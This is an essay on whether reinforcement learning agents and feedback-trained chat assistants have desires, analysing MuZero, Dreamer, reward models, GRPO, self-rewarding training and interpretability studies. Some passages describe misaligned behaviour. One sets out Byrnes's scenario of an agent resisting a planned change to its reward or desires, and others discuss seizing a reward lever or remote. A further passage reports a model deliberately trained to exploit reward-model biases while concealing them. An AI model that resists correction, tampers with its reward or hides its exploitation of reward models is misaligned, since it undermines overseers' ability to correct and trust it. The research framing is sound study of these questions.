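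Here the $R$s are rewards actually received, and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the search's estimate of the value $n$ steps later. For the trained agent's start square with $n = 2$, the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ whatever the predictor outputs. With $n = 1$, the target is 0.9 times the search's estimate for the doorway, and a predictor that wrongly predicted 0 reward for the cheese would lower that estimate. So predicted rewards enter the value targets only through the last term. In board games the target is the final result, so predicted rewards don't enter it.

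Predicted rewards also affect MuZero's policy, which learns to imitate a search that uses them. The reward predictor therefore drives some learning, but indirectly, by changing which actions the search prefers.

### How Dreamer learns from imagined rewards

Dreamer, another family of agents with learned models, uses its predictor differently. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, and Nature published it in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Its world model compresses each observation into a hidden state and learns to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder also learns to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state.

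Dreamer's actor learns entirely from imagined sequences. The world model starts from a stored moment of real experience and, with the actor choosing the actions, generates up to 16 steps. In the simplest version of the calculation, the actor then learns from an ordinary temporal-difference error in which the agent produces every term:

$$\hat\delta_t = \hat r_{t+1} + \gamma V(\hat s_{t+1}) - V(\hat s_t)$$

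The real algorithm averages over several lengths of lookahead, rescales the result and adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. When acting, Dreamer samples an action from the actor without looking ahead.

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. In the video game Minecraft, where a player must obtain a sequence of 12 items to get a diamond, every trained agent found diamonds without learning from human examples.

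The critic is less isolated from the environment than the actor because it also trains on stored real rewards, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined sequences. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed even this contact in the next version, Dreamer 4. They used event labels in 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by human contractors to mark when a player had completed each of 20 tasks. From these recordings, the agent learned a world model, an initial policy that copied the players, and a reward predictor. They then froze the network, including the predictor, and trained only the policy and value outputs on imagined play, without running the game. The resulting agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long test episodes and a diamond in 0.7%.

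The way Dreamer trains its actor is much closer to what Schroeder describes than anything in MuZero. The agent's hidden state represents a situation, the predictor turns that state into a reward, and the reward helps produce a positive learning signal that strengthens the dispositions that led to the situation. The agent itself computes the reward that trains Dreamer's actor, so the premise that something outside the agent computes it is false in this case.

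Dreamer fits Schroeder's theory less well in one respect. The theory requires that representing P as being the case tends to produce the signal. When Dreamer actually reaches the cheese, it stores the +1 to train the predictor and the critic later. The actor's positive signal comes when the model imagines the cheese, and people who imagine eating cheese don't thereby represent themselves as having it. A defender could reply that Dreamer has no separate format for imagined states. The actor and critic process them exactly as they process states based on observation, so in those components, imagining the cheese amounts to representing it as present.

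### Swapping the predictor

Suppose an experimenter changes only the reward predictor in a fully trained agent of each type, so that it predicts 1 for leaving either square and 0 for the cheese. The real rewards stay the same. The experimenter freezes the predictor because further training on real rewards would undo the change.

| Route from the start | Predicted return before the swap | Predicted return after the swap |
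|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the doorway, then leave | 0 | 0.9 |
| Go to the doorway, then step onto the cheese | 0.9 | 0 |

A MuZero-style agent that searched all three routes would leave on its next move, without any learning. A Dreamer-style agent would still walk to the cheese, because its actor never uses the predictor when it acts.

The Dreamer-style actor would change only after more imagined training, and slowly at first. Suppose it goes to the doorway 99% of the time. Nearly all its imagined sequences then end at the cheese, which now gives 0, so the critic's values fall towards 0. About once in 100 sequences, the actor imagines leaving the start square and gets an error of about 1. With the simple actor-critic rule and a learning rate of 0.5, one such error raises the probability of leaving from 1% to about 2.6%. After enough imagined sequences, the agent would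 leave every time, though in reality leaving has never produced any reward.

By the psychologists' test for habit, the MuZero-style agent's behaviour is goal-directed and the Dreamer-style agent's is habitual at first. Unlike the model-free agents, however, the Dreamer-style agent can lose its habit without eating the cheese again.

A real MuZero might do worse than this. Its search gives each action a bonus proportional to its probability under the policy. If the trained policy gives leaving a probability of 1%, the search can run for about 100 simulations before trying it, so an agent limited to 50 could still walk to the cheese. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. They suggest that by the end of training the policy has absorbed the benefits of search.

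The search also relies on old values for the states where it stops. If leaving gave a reward of 0.8 and the search went only one step deep, it would compare 0.8 for leaving with $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for the doorway, because the value function still gives the doorway 1. It would choose the doorway, although the predictor now predicts no reward for the cheese beyond it.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero can search using its learned model alone. They trained dozens of agents on a pole-balancing task, a moon-landing task and the Atari game Breakout, then removed the policy's influence on the search and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. On pole-balancing the agents did moderately well, though much worse than with a perfect simulator. On the other two tasks the search failed completely. The learned model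 was least accurate for the action sequences that the agent's own policy was least likely to take, which are the ones a swapped reward predictor would make attractive.

So the claim that a MuZero-style agent changes its choices immediately holds for an ideal searcher or a very small world. In a large game, the policy limits which of the predictor's outputs the search uses.

Theories of desire differ on what the swapped agents want. On the reward theory, the Dreamer-style agent plausibly wants to leave as soon as the swap happens, because representing leaving would now produce a positive signal. But it keeps going to the cheese, so an action theorist would say that it still wants cheese and will come to want something else. The two theories are easier to reconcile for the ideal MuZero-style agent, whose behaviour changes immediately.

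### Whether a predictor only reports reward

Both agents train their predictors to match an outside signal. One might therefore say that the predictor only forecasts reward, as a weather service forecasts rain, so any mismatch is an error in the predictor. On this view, the outside signal determines what is rewarding for the agent, and the predictor estimates it.

One reply is that a component's origin does not settle its role. Evolution presumably gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet things tended to be nutritious. Artificial sweeteners make this taste an inaccurate guide to calories, but someone who enjoys a diet drink still wants something sweet, and the taste is still part of what makes sweet things rewarding for that person. Similarly, a predictor can be wrong about the outside signal and still be what makes an outcome rewarding for the actor.

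The cases where the two disagree support this reply. Hafner and colleagues noticed that a new Dreamer agent's untrained predictor and critic sometimes output large false rewards, which delayed the start of learning. They fixed this by starting both components' output weights at zero. The false rewards caused a delay because the agent was learning from them. If the predictor's outputs had merely described the reward, false ones would have been harmless until something acted on them.

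In the third version of Dreamer, the critic learns from both predicted and recorded rewards. Suppose the frozen predictor gives the cheese 0, the store of experience records a reward of 1, and the critic trains on both equally often. If the predicted reward has a weight of 1 and the recorded reward a weight of 0.3, the critic's estimate for the doorway settles at $0.3 / 1.3 \approx 0.23$. An imagined step onto the cheese then produces an error of about −0.23. The real rewards soften the signal, but the actor still learns to avoid the cheese.

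When the predictor isn't frozen, the outside reward signal usually corrects it eventually. As long as the agent's stored experience includes visits to the cheese, training will push the prediction back to 1, and the actor will adjust to match. But if an agent came to predict 0 for the cheese before it had tasted any, it might learn to avoid cheese and never collect the evidence that would correct the prediction.

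The objector can fairly point out that the outside signal usually corrects the predictor. A reward theorist could accept this and say that the signal, like an upbringing, causes the agent to acquire its desires and sometimes to lose them. In Dreamer 4's final stage of training, the predictor has no outside signal to track and supplies every reward that the policy learns from, so the weather-service comparison is least convincing there. But the policy later acts without the predictor, so locating desire in the predictor raises the same problem as locating it in a critic that designers discard after training.

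A designer can also add the reward predictor last. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2026 study of agents that explore without task rewards, describes a setup in which task rewards train a separate predictor, actor and critic without altering the world model. One could attach a predictor of reward for cheese to one copy of this world model and a predictor of reward for leaving to another. The two agents would represent the world identically and differ only in what their predictors make rewarding.

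### What the hidden states represent

The reward theory also requires the agent to be able to represent what it desires. Dreamer's reward predictor takes the hidden state as input, so what the agent could desire depends on what that state contains.

The only purpose of MuZero's hidden state is to predict rewards, policies and values. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that it has no environmental meaning attached and need not hold enough information to reconstruct the screen. Nothing requires it to represent objects such as cheese, a ball or a chess piece.

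Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theoretical account of models like this. They use the Bellman update, which combines the expected next reward with the discounted value of the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma v(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same update for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets. A model can therefore be wrong about much of the environment and still support good planning. Suppose one door leads to cheese and another to grapes, each worth 1 and each ending the episode. A model that merged cheese and grapes into a single state would be value equivalent to the true model for any function that values them equally. Like the agent that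 could not smell the difference between cheddar and brie, an agent with the merged model could not want cheese more than grapes or grapes more than cheese, though it might want food in general.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the number of policies and functions grows, until only the true model remains. An agent with more to evaluate therefore needs a model that makes more distinctions. If cheese and grapes later led to different rewards, a model that treated them as the same would fail.

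*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that, under a modest assumption, minimizing a version of MuZero's training error also minimizes a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. However, He et al. found that in practice MuZero's value errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with each further step, even for the policy that had collected its training data.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) mapped MuZero's hidden states for MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and found that states with similar values lay close together. This is weak evidence that the hidden state represents little besides value, because nearby situations in MountainCar have similar values anyway.

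Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained a decoder to reconstruct the board or screen from MuZero's hidden state. For positions like those from late in training, it reproduced the stones in Go and Gomoku accurately. In Atari games the outlines mostly matched, but the ball in Breakout was missing and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. The reconstructions got worse as the model predicted further ahead, especially for small moving objects.

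These agents averaged about 359 in Breakout, close to the 383 of agents without a decoder, and they could hardly have done so without registering the ball. The decoder may have lost the ball because the ball covers very few pixels, so an object missing from the picture is weak evidence that the hidden state omits it. The accurately decoded stones are also weaker evidence than they look, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, which pushed the hidden states to hold whatever the decoder needed. An ordinary MuZero might represent less.

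*MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer must reconstruct each observation from its hidden state, which forces the hidden state to carry all the information about that observation. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 tasks by preventing either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction error from shaping the hidden states. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction error. A Dreamer agent would therefore probably represent the cheese even if cheese never produced reward, which gives the reward theory a representation that doesn't merely stand for reward. However, *MuDreamer* also proposes a version without the decoder that reconstructs observations, so designers can remove this feature and keep the rest of the agent.

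Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained classifiers and similar probes on three families of agents, including Dreamer, in three simple physical tasks, one of them pole-balancing. They reported errors as a percentage of the error a probe makes when its targets are shuffled. Errors were 0 to 7% for positions and angles in most conditions, and 3 to 22% for velocities. By the standard Tan borrows from Shea, the pole's angle is a good candidate for something these agents represent.

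Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested the agents' predictions. They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions, ran it forward without showing it the resulting observations, and compared its predicted hidden states with those it would have inferred from the real observations. Agents trained on rewards, including Dreamer, could score highly on the task while their predictions went badly wrong. On pole-balancing, predictions made from images had drifted away from the real events within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The researchers conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This conclusion calls for some caution because the recorded actions were generated by random behaviour. MuZero's model is least reliable on actions its own policy would avoid, and the same may be true of these agents.

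If the results hold up, such agents represent their present situation fairly well but their future poorly. Representing the present matters more for the reward theory, which requires a state that represents the pole as upright, whether or not the agent can predict where the pole will be in half a second. The poor representation of the future is a serious problem for a theory on which desire works through beliefs about what leads to what.

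Dreamer 4's model is more impressive on this point. Human players tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, with the model generating each new image from their key presses. They succeeded in 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to want a diamond.

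A reward predictor may not use everything the hidden state represents. In the maze experiments, the cheese was always near the top-right corner during training. If a Dreamer agent learned in those mazes, its hidden state might represent both the cheese and the corner, and its predictor might use either, since both would predict the +10 reward equally well. An experimenter could edit the two representations separately and see how the predicted reward changes. This would be a better test of what the agent wants than decoding the cheese from the hidden state, because it would show which representation contributes to the learning signal.

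### Desires that the learning process edits

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might be made safe, divides a model-based agent into a planner, which has desires and acts on them, and a process that edits those desires. He argues that the whole system maximizes reward, but the planner generally does not try to.

He pictures the editing process as a demon inside the planner's head. Suppose the planner gives a scenario 10 points of desirability, and when the scenario happens the reward signal is −5. The demon notices the discrepancy and lowers the score. Unlike the demon who controls Elsa's beliefs, this one doesn't understand the world or what the desires are about, so it changes the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The resulting desires may be inconsistent, so that the same plan looks attractive when described one way and unattractive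 when described another.

In computational terms, the planner's desires are the learned value function and the learned reward predictor together, and the demon is the learning algorithm that updates them. Byrnes explains why both the value function and the reward predictor are useful. In the cheese world, the value drops from 1 at the doorway to 0 on the cheese. Without a reward predictor, a planner could not distinguish collecting a reward from having overestimated the doorway's value.

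Byrnes uses "desire" for anything inside an agent that leads it to do one thing and not another, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist a cigarette. So his theory is closest to the action-based one, and the doorway counts as desired along with the cheese. It also reverses Schroeder's reward theory, because it locates desires in what the learning signal changes instead of in whatever sets that signal off. For an animal, this suggests that desires are learned evaluations, whereas Schroeder's theory suggests they are the arrangements that make food or company rewarding and so produce those evaluations.

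In a variation that he thinks is closer to the human brain, the learned part only estimates what a plan would involve, such as how much food it would bring. A simpler, inborn part then scores the plan according to the body's present needs. When someone gets hungry, plans for dinner become more attractive at once, without any new learning. This change in scoring resembles the predictor swap in an ideal MuZero-style agent.

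On this account, a reinforcement learning agent need not tamper with its reward signal, although many discussions of AI risk assume that such an agent wants reward itself and will seize control of the signal when it can. Suppose the cheese world has a lever that fixes the reward signal at 1 forever, and the planner's world model includes it. The planner judges the plan of pulling the lever by its present desires, and if those are about cheese, it has no desire to pull the lever. Byrnes therefore thinks that a robot controlled by a remote reward button might or might not try to grab the remote.

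If the planner once pulled the lever by accident, the signal would be 1, and the demon would raise the desirability of whatever the planner had in mind, perhaps including the signal itself. Byrnes thinks most people are in a similar position, with a weak desire to feel good for its own sake, but also caring about other things.

One objection is that this keeps the planner safe only while its predictor is inaccurate. MuZero trains its predictor to match whatever reward arrives. A predictor that generalized perfectly would predict a high reward for pulling the lever, and a planner that relied on it would pull the lever. The outcome depends on whether the predictor has learned to respond to cheese or to whatever raises the reward signal, and both fit the training data until someone pulls the lever.

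Byrnes expects a different type of tampering by default. Suppose the planner learns that its designer will soon move the +1 from the cheese to leaving the start square. By its present desires, a future in which it no longer goes for the cheese is bad, so it has a reason to stop the change. People mind some changes to their desires more than others. Byrnes would accept coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would very much mind if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He says that a planner could also come to like having its desires edited, but that designers would have to aim for this deliberately.

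## Reward models in the feedback training of assistants

Dreamer's reward predictor learns to predict a signal that comes from outside the agent. Similarly, developers train chat assistants with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. But a reward model is a separate network from the assistant, and its prediction becomes the assistant's reward. Because it processes language, it can represent far more about an answer than a game's scoring rule represents about cheese. It would be a good candidate for realizing a desire if it were part of the assistant.

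### How comparisons become a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the sample answers. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

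To build the reward model, the researchers took a model that had learned from the sample answers and replaced its last layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer.

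Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg. Answer A gives times for soft and hard eggs, answer B gives a history of the egg cup, and the contractors prefer A. If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. When A's score is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

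The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' sample answers averaged 0. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer desires and aversions from the reward model, because the same answer can get a positive or a negative score depending on where the researchers put the zero.

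It is also unclear whose preferences the scores represent. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned a mixture of preferences that may not exactly match anyone's.

### Training the assistant on the score

The assistant starts as a copy of the model that imitates the sample answers. In each episode it receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. The OpenAI researchers describe the reward model as part of the environment, where Sutton and Barto would also put it.

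The score is only a stand-in for people's judgement, and an assistant that learns to raise it far enough will find answers that score well without being good. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the assistant has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer that scores 1.5. The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$, so the reward is 1.2. Another answer scores 1.7, but the assistant has become 1,000 times as likely to give it, so its penalty is about 0.69 and its reward is only 1.01.

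The learning method is PPO. People who train language models often call its critic a value head, because it can be an extra output on a language model. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists at least four networks in this stage: the assistant, a frozen copy of the starting model used to compute the penalty, a frozen reward model, and a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model and then learns to estimate returns.

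The critic can start with the same weights as the reward model, but it learns to predict rewards instead of supplying them. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the rewards for one summary that a model wrote. The reward model's score of 4.5 comes at the token (a word or piece of a word) that ends the text, and the rewards for all the other tokens are drift penalties. The critic has to predict the total at every token.

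### Checking programs, rubrics and groups of answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the later training of language models into three types: teaching a model to follow instructions, tuning it to people's preferences, and training it on tasks where a program can verify the result. The last type is the newest, and it needs no reward model. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the assistant's final answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. For a programming task, a program can run tests on the assistant's code.

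Many tasks have no such check, so developers often use a language model as the judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a list of criteria for each question. On a medical benchmark, models trained with their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that rated each answer on a scale. On a science benchmark, the gain was up to 7%.

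*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning the judge's verdicts into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, negative for things an answer should avoid, and the verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the question is how to treat a sprained ankle. The criteria are advising rest (5), explaining when to see a doctor (3) and recommending a prescription painkiller (−2). An answer that only advises rest gets $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

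Developers can combine these sources of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that a mixture of checkable rewards and rubric rewards did better than either alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains on the verdicts of several judges at once and uses how much they disagree as part of the signal.

Whatever the source of the reward, the assistant can learn without a critic. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the assistant write a group of $G$ answers to the same question. The training program then compares each answer's reward, $r_i$, with the average for the group:

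$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the assistant writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong ones get −0.58 each.

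| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | (none) |

In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_i\big) - \beta D \Big]$$

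Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the assistant now gives answer $i$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. $D$ measures drift from the starting model. Clipping keeps each round of changes small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the correct answer's term rises from 1.73 to 2.08 as the answer becomes 20% more likely and then stops rising.

A critic is typically as large as the assistant, so leaving it out saves a lot of computing. *DeepSeekMath* still used a reward model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) scores answers with a rule-based program instead and also leaves out the drift penalty, so it keeps only the assistant from the older pipeline's four networks, along with a recent snapshot of the assistant for computing $\rho_i$.

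Advantages behave somewhat like dopamine responses. A correct answer drives a lot of learning when the others are wrong and none when all four are right, just as fully predicted juice produced no dopamine burst in the monkeys. But the expectation comes from the other three answers, which the training program then discards, and no part of the assistant stores it.

GRPO also poses a problem for measuring a desire's strength by how much learning it would drive. If the designer gives 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1, every advantage stays the same, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The size of a reward matters only relative to other rewards, such as points for politeness.

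### What each component could contribute to a desire

The checking program is the least promising candidate for realizing the assistant's desires, because it is in the same position as the simulator that rewards a CartPole agent. The assistant may represent its answer as correct, but this does not affect the program's result.

Designers can discard the critic after training without changing the assistant's behaviour, as they can with any critic that only trains a policy. This counts against the view that the critic realizes the assistant's desires. GRPO strengthens the objection, because an assistant trained with it can learn the same things without ever having a critic.

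The reward model comes closest to what Schroeder describes. It can represent an answer as clear, or as rude, and this representation helps produce a signal that strengthens or weakens dispositions. But those dispositions are in a different network, the assistant. The reward model stays frozen while the assistant learns from its scores, and the assistant doesn't use the reward model's representations. The reward theory requires the representation and the learning to occur in the same creature.

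One could count the assistant and its reward model together as that creature, much as Singh and colleagues included an internal critic in the organism along with the learner. The combined system would plausibly desire clear answers. However, developers release the assistant without the reward model, so this desire would vanish without any change in behaviour, as it would with a discarded critic. Extended-mind arguments don't help much, because the assistant can't consult its reward model while writing, just as the cheese agent can't consult its reward function.

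That leaves the assistant's weights, the only component that is always present. They suit the action-based theory much better than the cheese agent's policy does, because an assistant has information about which actions lead to which outcomes and can often find another way to help when the usual one is blocked. But the weights also hold its knowledge of grammar and geography and everything else it has learned, so saying that its desires are in its weights is about as informative as saying that a person's desires are in the brain.

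### A brain's reward system or a dog's trainer

The reward model might be compared to a dog trainer, who has her own view of what the dog should do and watches what it does. The dog still sits when told to after the trainer has gone home. Similarly, the assistant keeps the behavior it learned when the reward model is no longer used.

A reward model differs from a dog trainer with a biscuit because it gives the assistant nothing the assistant already wanted. A biscuit works because the dog already wants biscuits, and the dog's own dopamine system turns the taste into a learning signal. The reward model's score goes to a program that changes the assistant's weights directly, which is the job of the dog's dopamine system and not of the trainer. The reward model is more like the experimenters who used a laser to activate rats' dopamine neurons, since they decided when the learning signal would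 occur without relying on anything the rats wanted.

If the reward model does the dopamine system's job, perhaps it is the assistant's reward system, running on a different computer. The parity principle suggests that its location shouldn't matter. Its input matters more. When Juan's partner smiles, Juan's own perception of the smile sets off the signal. The reward model instead receives the finished text and forms its own representation of it, so the assistant's internal states affect the score only through the words.

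This difference is smaller than it sounds, because people's reward systems are also partly cut off from the rest of their minds. Someone can sincerely judge that a bag of crisps isn't worth eating and still get a strong reward response from every crisp, though the perception of each crisp is still their own.

The reward model and the assistant often have a common origin. The reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) started from the language model's final internal representation of the text, with a new, randomly initialized output on top. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT also started from a model that had learned from the sample answers. At first, then, a reward model may represent an answer in much the same way as the assistant does. The two are still separate, like identical twins. If one twin tastes a lemon and this changes how the other learns, the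 second twin still has not tasted the lemon.

The people who supply the comparisons can also correct the reward model, much as a dog's owner can correct a trainer, but nothing in the assistant can. In the 2019 work, the researchers could keep collecting people's judgements and periodically retrain the reward model on them.

On balance, the reward model is an outside controller with direct access to the assistant's learning. It would be more like a reward system if it took its input from the assistant's internal states and stayed connected to the assistant after release.

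### When one model answers and judges

Some training methods use no separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model writes answers and then scores them when prompted to act as a judge. The scores yield pairs of better and worse answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without a reward model. The model then writes and judges a new batch. Over the rounds, it got better at both following instructions and judging.

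Simonds and Lopez (2025) did something similar with number puzzles and integration problems in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, without giving the judge any correct answers. This works because checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem. A model that struggles to find an integral may still be able to differentiate a proposed answer and compare the result with the original function. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved by 8% over its starting point.

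Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, combines standards written by people with judgements made by a model. The developers write a list of principles, and a language model revises its own answers according to them. A model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the developers train a separate reward model on its choices.

Using the same weights for the judge and the assistant removes the problem about the twins, since the network that represents the answer as clear is also the network whose dispositions change. But it doesn't show that the judgement is the assistant's own, because the judge's standards depend on its prompt. If the developers asked the same model to reward rudeness, it could probably pick out the ruder answer just as reliably. Similarly, a teacher who marks exams for a board can apply the board's scheme expertly while privately thinking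 it rewards the wrong things. Her marks show that she understands the scheme, but we would need other evidence that she wants pupils to follow it.

The judging also happens in a separate episode, after the model has finished writing. An outside program runs the model again with a different prompt, reads off a score and changes the weights. Someone who marked her own essays, and whose habits then changed overnight without any effort on her part, would have supplied the standard for the change. But she would still lack the connection Schroeder has in mind, in which perceiving the thing directly sets off the learning.

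*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even purer form of self-reward, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Their rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, so training favours the first. If each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the first answer's probability goes from 0.6 to 0.69 and then to 0.84. The reward comes entirely from the model, but it reflects no judgement about which answer is better. Training only strengthens the answer that was already most probable, so coming from inside the model isn't enough to make a reward a desire.

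A better test would be whether the judgement affects the model's answers without any training. If a model drafts an answer, judges it rude and rewrites it without being asked, its standard affects its behaviour in some of the ways people expect a desire to. A model that applies the standard only when prompted to judge has an ability to evaluate.

### What assistants carry away from training

The reward source is absent when people use an assistant, but training could leave a representation of it inside the assistant. The clearest evidence comes from a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed in 2025 to have such a representation. They trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for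 mentioning them.

After this later training, the model exploited biases from the list that the training had left out. It also became more likely to exploit new biases that it encountered only in a prompt. Unlike the cheese agent with its blocked doorway, this model adapted its behavior when it received new information about what reward models score highly. Under the action-based theory, that is good evidence that the model desires to produce what reward models score highly.

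In a March 2025 study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers examined the model's internal activity. They trained a second network to break the activity down into features, each active for a particular kind of content. One feature responded to the invented study and its biases. The researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active for all 100. Without this format, it was active for only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris.

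They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. One of the untrained biases was toward poems with an extra rhyme about the task of writing them, and suppressing the features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. In another test, the model had listed some top law schools and was about to add unrelated advice. It told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples before the suppression and 6% after, and to vote in 56% before and 0% after.

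The chocolate bias, which the model had practised in training, worked differently. When someone asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate". Most of the influence came from other features that respond to recipes in general. Training had apparently built a direct habit alongside the more general tendency. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, but the difference matters to both reward theorists and action theorists.

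These features are more like a desire than the maze network's cheese detector was, because they are active in every conversation and combine with the topic, such as poetry or law, to produce a suitable response. Still, they might only represent the fact that the assistant is the sort of system the documents describe. The suppression tests cannot show whether the features represent a desire or a belief, because removing a belief about reward models would also stop the behaviour. A more informative test would edit the features so that the model sought low scores while its information about the biases stayed the same.

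Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used DPO in place of reinforcement learning, and their model also exploited five biases that they had kept out of this stage of training. Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers produced less of this generalization. They found a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a film recommendation, and when it processed the invented documents. But in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to technical content such as chemistry, so it is not a clean representation of reward models. The evidence about the feature is also only correlational.

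Both groups put the reward source into the model's training documents, so it remains open whether ordinary feedback training, without such documents, produces anything similar. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a more direct way to check. The method trains a model on feedback, trains probes to predict the feedback signal from the model's activity, and tests whether the probes rely on features that another language model classifies as relevant to the feedback. A successful probe would show that the model carries information about what its trainers rewarded. Finding out whether the model uses that information would then require changing it.

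*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes a search for something closer to a critic. The researchers trained a small network to estimate, from a language model's activity, the probability that the model would reach the right answer. The estimate remained about as accurate when they used less than 1% of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons. In a model that had learned mathematics from checkable rewards, they set the top 1% of neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%.

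The value neurons are interesting to anyone who locates desire in expected reward. Correctness was the reward, so a critic would estimate the chance of being correct, and the assistant holds such an estimate while it works. But the value neurons may only represent the assistant's confidence, which can differ from desire, since a student can be quite sure of failing an exam and still badly want to pass. Question length predicted success nearly as well, with an average score of 0.62 against 0.67 for the value neurons, where 0.5 is chance.

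The damage to the model's mathematics is also hard to interpret. Factual recall barely changed, which suggests that the neurons have a special role in reasoning, but the difference could also arise because small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long calculation than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons they selected may overlap with ones that simply have large values, and they call their evidence preliminary.

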